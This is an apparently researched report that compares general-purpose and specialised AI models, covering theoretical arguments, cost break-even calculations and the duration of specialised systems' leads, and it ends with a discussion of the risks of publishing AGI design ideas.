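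Several of the cases fit this explanation well. OpenAI's engineers wrote an elaborate procedure for o1-ioi, and o3 did better without it. AlphaProof needed hand-translated problems and a tree search, and later models needed neither. In weather forecasting, networks trained on past data now beat hand-written physics models on most measures.

However, the lesson favours general *methods*, and a general method can produce a very narrow model. GraphCast is a success for learning over built-in knowledge, but it can only forecast the weather. Sutton's own examples are similar, since the program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. The lesson is therefore little help in deciding whether one model should do everything.

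One agent that builds models of machines, GPT-6 Astra, included a term for the running-in of a new tool in its program for milling cutters. This is the sort of domain knowledge that Sutton warns against, but the agent added it rather than a human expert. Sutton ends his essay by calling for agents that can make discoveries themselves instead of containing the ones people have already made, so he might well count this program in favour of his view.

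Sutton also doesn't say how long general methods will take to overtake specialised ones. He accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a hospital choosing software this year may care only about the short term.

### Transfer and Garfinkel's account

Another argument for generality is transfer, where learning one task helps with another. Hindi text probably helped Gemini with Bhojpuri, and weather data helped Aurora with air pollution. But transfer works only when the tasks have something in common, and most web text has little in common with a table of numbers.

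In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel began a more detailed account of when generality is useful with the case against it. He observed that it is often easier to build two systems that each do one task well than one system that does both. For example, researchers found it easier to train a program for one Atari game than for all of them. Similarly, large organisms have more specialised cells, and complex economies have more specialised workers.

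He later listed some factors that instead favour general training, including a shortage of data. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, a developer could train a sonnet-writing program on nothing else. Shakespeare wrote only 154, so it is better to train on English in general and then fine-tune on the sonnets.

The translation results match this quite closely, since a small dedicated system won for Chinese but not for Icelandic, which has far less text. Tables fit too, because language models have an advantage there only when past cases are scarce. Weather forecasters have decades of global data and can manage without other data from the web. Contest programming fits less well, because general-purpose models lead even though developers have plenty of problems to train a specialised model on. The reasoning that general-purpose models learn elsewhere may help, or they may lead only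 because the largest companies spend the most on them.

Garfinkel also mentioned uncertainty about which tasks will come up. A doctor may ask a chatbot about any disease, so a broad model is useful, but a hospital that predicts readmissions asks the same question about every patient. The last factor is the effort of coordinating several systems. Google DeepMind used two systems for the 2024 mathematics olympiad but one in 2025.

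As he pointed out, the data argument shows only that general training is useful. A company can train a general model, fine-tune it for one job and sell only the narrow version. The best dedicated translation systems are made this way.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known theoretical argument for specialisation comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. One of them concerns yes-or-no predictions for cases that were not in the training data. With n such cases there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. If all of them are equally likely, every learning algorithm A has the same average accuracy:

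(1/2ⁿ) Σ accuracy(A, f) = 1/2

Here f is one possible set of answers, and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose an algorithm has to predict whether each of three new patients will return to hospital, and all eight possible sets of outcomes are equally likely. Whatever the algorithm predicts, one set agrees with it on all three patients, three sets agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none, so it gets an average of (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8, or 1.5, correct out of 3. Training data can't help, because the eight sets are equally likely whatever happened to earlier patients. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also uses a case with eight equally likely situations, in which an algorithm's expected error is again 1/2.

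The no-free-lunch theorems apply to specialised algorithms as much as to general-purpose ones. Averaged over all possible problems, boosted trees do no better than random guessing. Yet *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorems to argue that there can be no general-purpose algorithm and that each domain needs its own.

The result also depends on the assumption that all sets of answers are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this is far from true of real problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most possible datasets have no pattern, so no program that produces one is much shorter than the dataset. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Real datasets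 can be shortened by far more than that, so they have patterns to learn.

A standard formula shows why this matters. With probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained model. Take a million examples and δ = 0.05. If 10,000 bits describe the model, its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. If the model needs a million bits, enough to memorise every yes-or-no answer, the margin is 59 points and the guarantee is worthless. Nothing in the formula depends on the subject, so a learner that prefers simple explanations can work in many fields.

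Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned real patterns, with guarantees about their accuracy on new data. This is good evidence that very different tasks share some structure, but it doesn't show whether a vision network would beat boosted trees on airline delays, which is what a user choosing between the two needs to know.

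Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that justifying an algorithm requires showing that it suits the problems that actually occur. A common reply to the theorems is that real-world problems are not all equally likely, but he never claimed they were, and this fact alone does not justify any particular algorithm. His example is a scientist who tests several algorithms on held-out data and deliberately picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this works as well as picking the best, so people who would never do it are already assuming something about the world.

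The two sides are closer than they seem. Wolpert says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with its problems, and Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that neural networks are aligned with many real ones. Alignment predicts the table's results better than the theorems alone, which don't predict any row. TabPFN and language models each do well on the kind of data they learned from.

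### Limited capacity

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, cite the no-free-lunch theorems but also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of computation among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where the tasks require conflicting changes to the same weights and performance on each gets worse. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a single AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

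The evidence for this is strongest for small models. After fine-tuning, both Lang1 and NVIDIA's small contest model beat much larger untuned models. A small model has limited capacity, so it makes sense to use it for one job.

The argument is weaker for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat dedicated translation systems in most language pairs even though it also handles mathematics, medicine and programming. Each task's share falls to zero only if there is an unlimited number of unrelated tasks, but people want help with a limited number of overlapping ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

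Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a single system could match the specialists by sending each query to a specialised part of itself. Many large models already work a little like this. NVIDIA's large contest model, for example, uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time. If that counts as specialisation, Goldfeder and colleagues may be right about how capable systems work inside, but a customer could still buy one product for everything.

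They do not dispute the bitter lesson. They expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model as computation grows, but they think the model will still benefit from working only on proteins. This is consistent with the weather results, where learned models use less physics than simulations but remain specialised.

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks. An agent that builds a good model of an unfamiliar machine in about half an hour does well on that measure. But the agent is a language model, so its success is somewhat at odds with their argument that such models' errors grow exponentially with the length of the text. If each of 10,000 tokens had a 0.1% chance of ruining a proof, only about one proof in 22,000 would survive (0.999^10,000). Models with perfect scores at the mathematics olympiad clearly do much better, probably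 because they can find and correct their mistakes.

### Private data

A general-purpose model can't learn from records its developer has never seen. This is probably the best explanation for Lang1's success, and older results support it. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, clinical models with only 345 million parameters clearly beat general-purpose models given only a few examples in the prompt, even when there was little labelled data for fine-tuning.

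By contrast, the medical models that did badly in *BRIDGE* were trained mostly on published research, which general-purpose models can also be trained on. Specialising seems to add little when it relies on public text, but it can add a lot when it draws on private records.

*Position*, a 2026 paper on AI assistants, extends the argument to individuals. It considers wearable assistants, home robots and software that does a person's daily tasks on the web, and argues that the most important data for all of them come from the person's own use of the product after deployment. No amount of earlier training on the web could supply such data.

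But private data do not always require a specialised model. Retrieval may be enough when the model needs only a few examples, as with invoices. It is less likely to be enough for predicting readmissions, where the useful signal is spread over hundreds of thousands of notes. The data's owner can also let an agent work on the private data and build the model, if security rules allow it. General-purpose models can also lose when the data are public, as they do in weather forecasting.

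### Many bounded services

If each approach keeps some tasks, a broad AI system might consist of many parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translation or design. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, would combine separate parts for vision, planning and speech. The collection could become as capable as any single general agent, especially because one of the services would be developing new ones.

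That last idea has held up well. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study provide this kind of service, and weather agents call a separate forecasting model and write up its output.

Drexler was less successful in predicting where the boundaries would fall. He saw little benefit in compressing many abilities into one system, but the report came out just before GPT-2, and language models have since done many jobs with a single set of weights. Developers pay for the training once and spread the cost across all these uses. Drexler also preferred bounded services for safety reasons, and the commercial appeal of broad models does not answer that part of the argument.

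### Two comparisons that leave model size open

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE) uses 1,116 questions to test how well models interpret images and measurements from chemistry, biology and materials science. General-purpose models averaged 37.3% and science-specialised ones 25.0%, which at first looks like strong evidence against specialisation. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised one scored 29.0%.

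All four specialised models come from one developer's family, Intern, because few others could handle the images. Many of the questions also depend on reading a graph or a microscope image precisely, which scientific training on text may not improve. SEE compares the Intern models with general-purpose models of any size, including the strongest from the largest companies.

The October 2026 study of Jev, *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, has a more interesting pattern. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, gives a probability to each answer on a list and never writes out any reasoning. The study used 13 multiple-choice tests, of which these are five:

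| Test | Jev (%) | Median of six leading language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (similar subjects, more reasoning) | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| AQuA-RAT (mathematical word problems) | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 75.0 | 92.7 |

Jev falls further behind as the questions require more steps. Unlike a language model, it can't write out a calculation before it chooses an answer. Even Mistral 7B, a small model that was at least 13 points behind Jev on every other test, did slightly better than Jev on MathQA. The ability to work through a problem in text may also help explain why general-purpose models do so well at programming and proofs, where there is a lot to gain from it.

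The study doesn't report Jev's size, so its results can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size either. Whether Jev is specialised in the usual sense is also debatable, because its answers are narrow in form but cover dozens of academic subjects.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

A specialised model can be worth building even if it is no more accurate, because it may cost less to run. Let F be the cost of building it, s its cost per query and g the general-purpose model's cost per query. After N queries the specialised model has cost F + sN and the general one gN. The two are equal when

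N = F/(g − s)

As an invented example, suppose a specialised model costs $90,000 to build and 0.1 cents per query, while a general-purpose model costs 1 cent per query. The specialised model saves 0.9 cents per query, so it pays for itself after 10 million queries. That would take 100 days for a company with 100,000 queries a day and about 27 years for a clinic with 1,000 a day.

General-purpose models also get cheaper. If their price falls from 1 cent to half a cent per query, the specialised model saves only 0.4 cents per query and needs 22.5 million queries to break even. If the general-purpose price per query (g) falls to the specialised model's cost per query (s) or below, the specialised model never pays for itself on cost alone.

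Improvements in the base model add another cost. Suppose the company has to rebuild its model every 200 days to keep up, at $45,000 each time. With 40,000 queries a day, it saves $360 a day. Without rebuilds, it would recover the original $90,000 in 250 days, but the first one, on day 200, raises the total to $135,000, which takes 375 days to recover. With 25,000 queries a day, it saves $45,000 every 200 days, which is only enough to pay for each rebuild, so it never recovers the original cost.

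All this assumes that the two models are equally accurate, but small differences in accuracy can matter more than the price. If a mistake costs $5 and the specialised model is right one percentage point more often, the extra accuracy is worth 5 cents per query, over five times the saving on computation. The break-even point then falls from 10 million queries to about 1.5 million. If the specialised model is one point less accurate, it loses money on every query.

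A company can send easy queries to a cheap specialised model and the rest to a general-purpose model, provided it can tell which are which. The Jev study suggests testing whether the specialised model's own probabilities could be used to decide.

Agents could change the calculation most, because they reduce F. If an agent can write a suitable program for $45, another invented figure, the program pays for itself after 5,000 queries, and rebuilding it costs little more than an ordinary software update. Better general-purpose models might then lead to more specialised ones, at least for tasks where the owner has good training data.

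## How long specialised systems have kept their lead

A company that builds a specialised model has to recover the cost while the model is still ahead, so it needs some idea of how long its lead will last. The table gives dates for the main cases so far and for two older ones from 2023. An overtaking is the first time a general-purpose model matches or beats the best specialised method on the same test under comparable conditions, though some cases only roughly meet that standard. Each lead runs from the specialised result to the publication of the general-purpose result.

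| Task | Specialised result | Overtaking | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial text | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, May 2023 | 2 months |
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, March 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 8 months |
| Contest programming | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 months |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, July 2025 | 12 months |
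| Translation | dedicated systems, no clear starting date | by 2025 in most language pairs, but not English to Chinese | unknown |
| Weather | GraphCast, 2022 | none | about 4 years so far |
| Data tables | boosted trees, no clear starting date | none, except by domain foundation models | many years so far |
| Hospital notes | Lang1, 2025 | none reported | about a year so far |

Other dates would be just as reasonable. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* tested an early, unreleased version of o3, and measuring to o3's release in April 2025 would make that lead seven months. The mathematics systems faced different problems in different years, and the 2025 set was unusually easy. According to Epoch AI, only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower on the coach's difficulty scale. Measuring to the perfect score that Chen reported in July 2026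 would double the mathematics lead to 24 months.

In the hospital case, Lang1's test notes are private, and its developers compared it with general-purpose models that are now old. A newer model might already do better without anybody having checked.

### BloombergGPT and financial text

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with about 50 billion parameters, on financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compares the model with three general-purpose models, chosen partly because the developers had access to them, and adds published GPT-3 scores where available. The comparison does not include GPT-4, which came out in the same month as the paper.

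Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, made the missing comparison on five public tests and also included small models trained for each task. The scores are accuracy for the last test and F1 for the others, all out of 100.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence of financial news positive or negative? | 51 | 86 | 84 |
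| Is a post or headline positive about a particular topic? | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| What does a headline say about a commodity's price? | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Which names appear in a financial agreement? | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions that require calculations from company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names. Its financial training probably doesn't explain that win, because GPT-NeoX, a general-purpose model less than half its size, did equally well on the same test.

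The small trained models still stayed ahead of GPT-4 on headlines, on finding names, and on a test of how companies and people are related (56 to 47). However, they depended on training data similar to the task. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on general text.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from its own paper instead of running the model themselves. They also had no results for GPT-4 on Bloomberg's 12 internal tests, where the company's private data might have helped most.

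The two-month lead in the table is the time it took to publish a comparison. GPT-4 already existed when the BloombergGPT paper appeared, so BloombergGPT may never have been ahead of it on most of these tests. Nearly two years later, *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) still called BloombergGPT one of the most advanced financial language models, while noting that it scored 43% on the calculation questions, below the 47% scored by members of the public.

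### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google announced Med-PaLM 2, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on medical questions, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Med-PaLM 2's best score was 86.5% on MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing-exam questions. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. An unreleased base version of GPT-4 scored 86.1%, or about five fewer correct answers than Med-PaLM 2 on the 1,273 questions.

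In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Their method, Medprompt, starts with practice questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and the software discards any question that GPT-4 gets wrong, since the reasoning is probably faulty.

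When a test question arrives, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's own reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer. The order is changed because GPT-4 tends to choose options in certain positions regardless of their content.

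The written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points. Including examples in the prompt and voting over the reordered options each added about 2.2. In a simpler version of the test, using GPT-4's explanations as examples gave a score of 86.9%, compared with 83.8% for explanations that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine medical tests and tied on the ninth. One of the wins, on questions about research abstracts, was by a single question out of 500. But the comparison favoured Med-PaLM 2, because its score on each test was the best from several prompting methods and it could use up to 44 model calls per question.

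It is debatable whether this was a victory for a general-purpose system, because Medprompt is a scaffold that draws on a store of medical questions. But the rest of the scaffold is not specific to medicine. When given practice questions from other fields, Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores on eight tests in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests.

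Contamination is a more serious concern, since MedQA is public. Nori and colleagues cite an earlier check that found no sign of memorised questions, but they accept that such checks can't rule out contamination. They also set aside a fifth of each test until they had finished designing the prompts, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part. This shows they hadn't tuned the prompts to particular questions, but GPT-4 could still have seen those questions in training.

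GPT-4 was available throughout the eight months that Med-PaLM 2 led, but it took researchers that long to find a good way to use it. A specialised system can therefore lose its lead even if no new general-purpose model comes out.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes medical pretraining as crucial when models were small, and reports that larger general-purpose models have since done better without it. The best systems of both kinds now answer nearly every MedQA question correctly, so the test can no longer show a meaningful lead for either kind.

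### Leads that have not ended

The four completed leads in the table lasted just under seven months on average. This average is a poor guide to how long a new lead will last, because it leaves out the leads that are still going, which tend to be longer.

Leaving out leads that haven't ended can make the average much too low. In an invented example, three leads ended after 5, 12 and 24 months, and two others are still unbroken after 36 and 48 months. The three that ended lasted an average of 13.7 months. Counting the other two as if they ended today raises the average to 25 months, which is still too low because both will last longer.

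A standard method assumes that every lead has the same constant rate λ of ending per month. The chance that a lead lasts longer than t months is then e^(−λt). The five leads add up to 5 + 12 + 24 + 36 + 48 = 125 months, with three endings, and the likelihood of these results is

L(λ) = λ³ e^(−125λ)

This is highest when λ = 3/125, or 2.4% a month. The estimated average lead is 1/λ = 125/3, or about 42 months, three times the average of the completed leads. The estimate is very uncertain because only three leads ended, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is 17 months to 17 years.

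Leads are also unlikely to end at a constant rate, because tasks differ, as the previous section's comparison of text and numbers suggests. If the three completed leads were in text tasks and the two unbroken ones in weather and tables, a single rate would describe neither group. The text leads would average 13.7 months, while the other two would have lasted 84 months in total without ending. There would be less than a 5% chance of those two lasting that long if the true average for their group were below 28 months. The data give no upper limit for that average, and some of these leads may never end.

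The rate probably also changes over time, because general-purpose models have improved faster since late 2024. The leads in the table are not fully independent either, since GPT-4 ended two of them.

The choice of cases can affect the estimate more than the formula does. Researchers tend to publish when a chatbot beats a specialised system, but usually not when one loses to a weather model for another year, so a list drawn from published papers will contain too many short leads. A list of specialised systems still in use will contain too many long ones, because it leaves out the systems that lost quickly. In the example, adding one unbroken 20-year lead would raise the estimate from 42 to 122 months.

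### Leads that come back

A specialised system can also regain the lead when its developers build on a newer general-purpose model. At IOI 2026, the system that Ficek and colleagues built on Nemotron 3 Ultra outscored every human contestant. OpenEvidence, which also builds on language models, lost to general-purpose models on doctors' queries in February 2026 but beat newer ones in a June study with a different design.

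It is unclear how long either system was ahead. Ficek and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models on the 2026 problems, and by October two of those models had perfect scores on a set that included these problems. The time until a general-purpose model first overtakes a specialised product can also understate how long the product stays useful, if its developer keeps rebuilding it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

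If general progress in AI predicted when general-purpose models overtake specialised ones, a company could estimate when its own specialised model would fall behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one measure of that progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

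Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, the WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

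Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In 2026 the record rose from 156 in February (GPT-5.3 Codex) to 159 in March (GPT-5.4 Pro) and 162 in April (GPT-5.5 Pro), then rose slightly again in June (Claude Fable 5).

These readings make it possible to check how much general progress came before each overtaking.

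| Task | ECI near the start of the lead | ECI at the overtaking, or in June 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 126 (GPT-4) | 126 (GPT-4) | 0 |
| Contest programming | 143 (o1, the basis of o1-ioi) | 147 (o3) | 4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 148 (o3-pro) | 18 |
| Weather | 126 (GPT-4) | 162 (Claude Fable 5), no overtaking | 36 |

The mathematics figures are for the best public models, since the models that won gold in 2025 were unreleased. Even allowing for that, specialised systems do not lose their lead after any particular rise in the index.

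Models with similar ECI scores can also differ widely on a single task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models all scored between 142 and 146, yet human raters put Gemini about 30 points ahead of Claude 4 for translation into Icelandic. Specialisation can make as large a difference. Nemotron 3 Ultra and o1 both have an ECI of about 143, but the contest system built on Nemotron beat every human at IOI 2026, while o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field in 2024. The Nemotron system had two more years of progress in training methods and scaffolds, which its base model's ECI does not reflect.

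The index is even less useful for judging progress on weather or hospital records, because it contains only benchmark scores and most of its benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge or programming. It has separate versions only for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. GraphCast can't get an ECI, because a model needs results on at least four benchmarks and GraphCast accepts only grids of weather data. The index therefore can't show how far GraphCast is ahead of general-purpose models or whether the gap is closing.

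*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index can miss differences between chatbots even on tests it includes, so it is unlikely to predict their results on a kind of data it leaves out.

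Ho and colleagues also forecast the index, but not when general-purpose systems will overtake specialised ones. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a capability of 4.4 on the paper's original scale, or very roughly 190 on the current one. They estimate that a model at that level could complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and what might slow it down.

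Predicting when general-purpose models will overtake a specialised system also requires knowing how fast the specialised system is improving. Suppose it is 10 points ahead on some test and general-purpose models gain 6 points a year. They would catch up in 20 months if the specialised system stood still, in five years if it gained 4 points a year, and never if it gained 6. Developers of specialised models for weather and tabular data have kept improving them, so a forecast based only on general-purpose progress would give too early a date.

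## Arguments over the risk of publishing designs

General-purpose models improve partly because researchers find better ways to build and train them, and some people worry that publishing such ideas could itself be dangerous. In *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one writer was drafting a post about a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The writer thought it might be possible to build the design with current technology in three to five years, but admitted that it might well not work, and asked whether posting it would still be a hazard.

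Researchers already publish many machine-learning papers, some of which help people build better models. A design for a general-purpose system therefore needs special treatment only if publishing it adds more risk than publishing an ordinary paper.

### Ideas, results, code and weights

A design idea describes how to build or train a system, without the code or the trained weights. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that ideas, code and weights help different people. A strong idea matters most to very capable groups that were already close to having it themselves. Code matters more to less capable groups, since experts can rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford the training.

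Experimental results also show readers which of many plausible ideas are worth trying. Conjecture, an AI safety company, considers even a hint of this kind hazardous. Its internal policy covers the news that the company is using an already published technique to train networks faster, because the news would draw attention to the technique. By the same reasoning, readers learn much less from an untested design by an unknown author than from the same design with a graph showing that it works.

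Much of the literature on openness is about releasing model weights, and its conclusions don't transfer easily to publishing designs. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warn that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it for harmful uses. Someone who has only a design must first write the code, collect the data and pay for the training.

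### Marginal risk and rediscovery

Marginal risk is the risk an act adds to what would have existed without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for openly released models, comparing them with existing alternatives such as closed models. The main alternative to publishing a design is that somebody else has the same idea later.

Suppose n groups are working independently and each would find the idea at a rate of r per year. The rates add up, so the average wait until the first discovery is 1/(nr) years. If the first group to find the idea would publish it, publishing today brings it forward by that much. With r = 0.5:

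| Groups | Average wait | Chance that nobody has found the idea after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 61% |
| 2 | 1 year | 37% |
| 5 | 0.4 years | 8% |
| 10 | 0.2 years | 0.7% |

An original idea therefore carries more marginal risk than an obvious one, provided that it works.

The result changes if groups keep their discoveries to themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that new insights about algorithms increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. If all ten groups kept the idea secret, each would wait an average of two years to discover it independently. Publication would then bring the idea forward by an average of two years, rather than ten weeks, for any group that doesn't have it yet.

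Groups also differ in how quickly they would find the idea. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies similar mathematics to the release of model weights and argues for measuring the delay separately for each actor. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere, and these may be defenders more often than sophisticated attackers. As an invented example, suppose a leading company would find a design at a rate of 1 per year and a university safety group at 0.2 per year. Publishing the design saves the company one year on average and the university group five. But it also saves five years for a careless start-up with a rate of 0.2, so this is a reason to publish only if the slower groups would mostly use the idea well.

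The calculation treats the groups as independent and their rates as constant, but the groups read the same papers, and one new result may lead several of them to the idea in the same month. A bigger problem is that it assumes the idea works and somebody uses it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the idea works and a 10% chance that a capable group believes in it enough to build it. With one rival group, publication then brings a working idea forward by an average of 2 years × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 years, or about 18 hours.

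That average combines a 99.9% chance of no effect with a 0.1% chance of a two-year effect, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If a thousand people each publish such a design, about one of the designs will have the two-year effect. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar problem with models, where a series of releases that each add little risk could together add a lot. It therefore recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before judging each addition.

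### The case for extra risk

A better method of reading X-rays improves one task, while a better way to train language models could improve programming, persuasion and cyberattacks at once. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that basic AI research tends to produce techniques with very wide uses, so researchers can't easily publish only the harmless applications. But he was describing most work on deep learning and reinforcement learning, not just plans for complete systems. A new design has wider uses than a weather model, but so does an ordinary method of training networks faster. Publishing the design would be riskier than publishing that method only if the design offered a much larger improvement.

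Publication also can't be undone, whereas a group that withholds a finding can still publish it later, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. This is true of every paper, but it is a stronger reason to wait when the possible harm is large and the author is unsure.

The people who act on a published idea may not be the most careful ones. Wasil and colleagues argue that even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very safety-conscious, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. The risk grows with the number of groups. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of going ahead without proper precautions, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

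Bostrom expects a modest increase in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and is more concerned that it could make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would lose first place by doing so. A developer with a large lead could also use a safe version that runs a hundred times slower, at least for a while.

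Some people would go further and restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a proposed international halt to superintelligence development. A halt that controlled only AI chips might fail, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they had. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 measures that could support restrictions on research, including whistleblower schemes and reviews before publication. The paper doesn't specify which research governments should restrict, so it is unclear whether the restrictions would cover a speculative design.

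### Policies for holding ideas back

Conjecture's policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups about a private one. A new project starts as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. A private project can be made public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Even inside the company, people learn only what they need to know. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%, rising to 74% if each has a 99% chance.

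Under these rules, a promising AGI design would probably start out secret. But the policy is for a company that experiments on large models and might discover something that demonstrably works. According to the policy's background considerations, 99% of ideas "are not solutions", and their whole value comes from sharing them.

Wasil and colleagues propose three measures for AI laboratories. A review board with members from the safety, governance and security teams would advise on important publications. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks and alternatives to full disclosure. A laboratory would time-stamp a sensitive paper and keep it in a private, encrypted repository until another team published something similar. The model for this is Robert Hooke, who first published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could prove the discovery was his without revealing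 it.

The repository is meant partly for new architectures, so it suits designs quite well. It would also do little harm when rediscovery is likely, since the wait would be short. But if every laboratory used one, nobody would publish first, and papers would come out only when a time limit expired. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to judge whether two findings are similar enough, and that the repository could delay information useful for safety. They suggest letting researchers apply for exemptions.

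### The case against extra risk

Most untested ideas fail. In *Is it worth avoiding detailed discussions of expectations*, a LessWrong commenter claims that people who think of obvious improvements will look at the AI papers six months later and find that somebody has already tried them all. This anecdote covers only obvious ideas, whereas the rediscovery calculation gives more weight to original ones. But an original idea from someone who can't test it is also less likely to work, and readers have few ways to tell it from the many that won't work.

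Even a good idea needs computing power and engineering. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors provide. That is within reach of a university group or a small company, so the need for computing power doesn't make published ideas harmless. However, practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments do badly at larger scales. A small group could find that a design is promising, but would need far more computation to show that it beats the leading models.

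Engineering may be as much of an obstacle. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, AI agents failed to match the results of a recent training method even when they had the text of the paper. A speculative design would normally leave out much more than that paper, which described a method that worked. Related research has tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from ideas.

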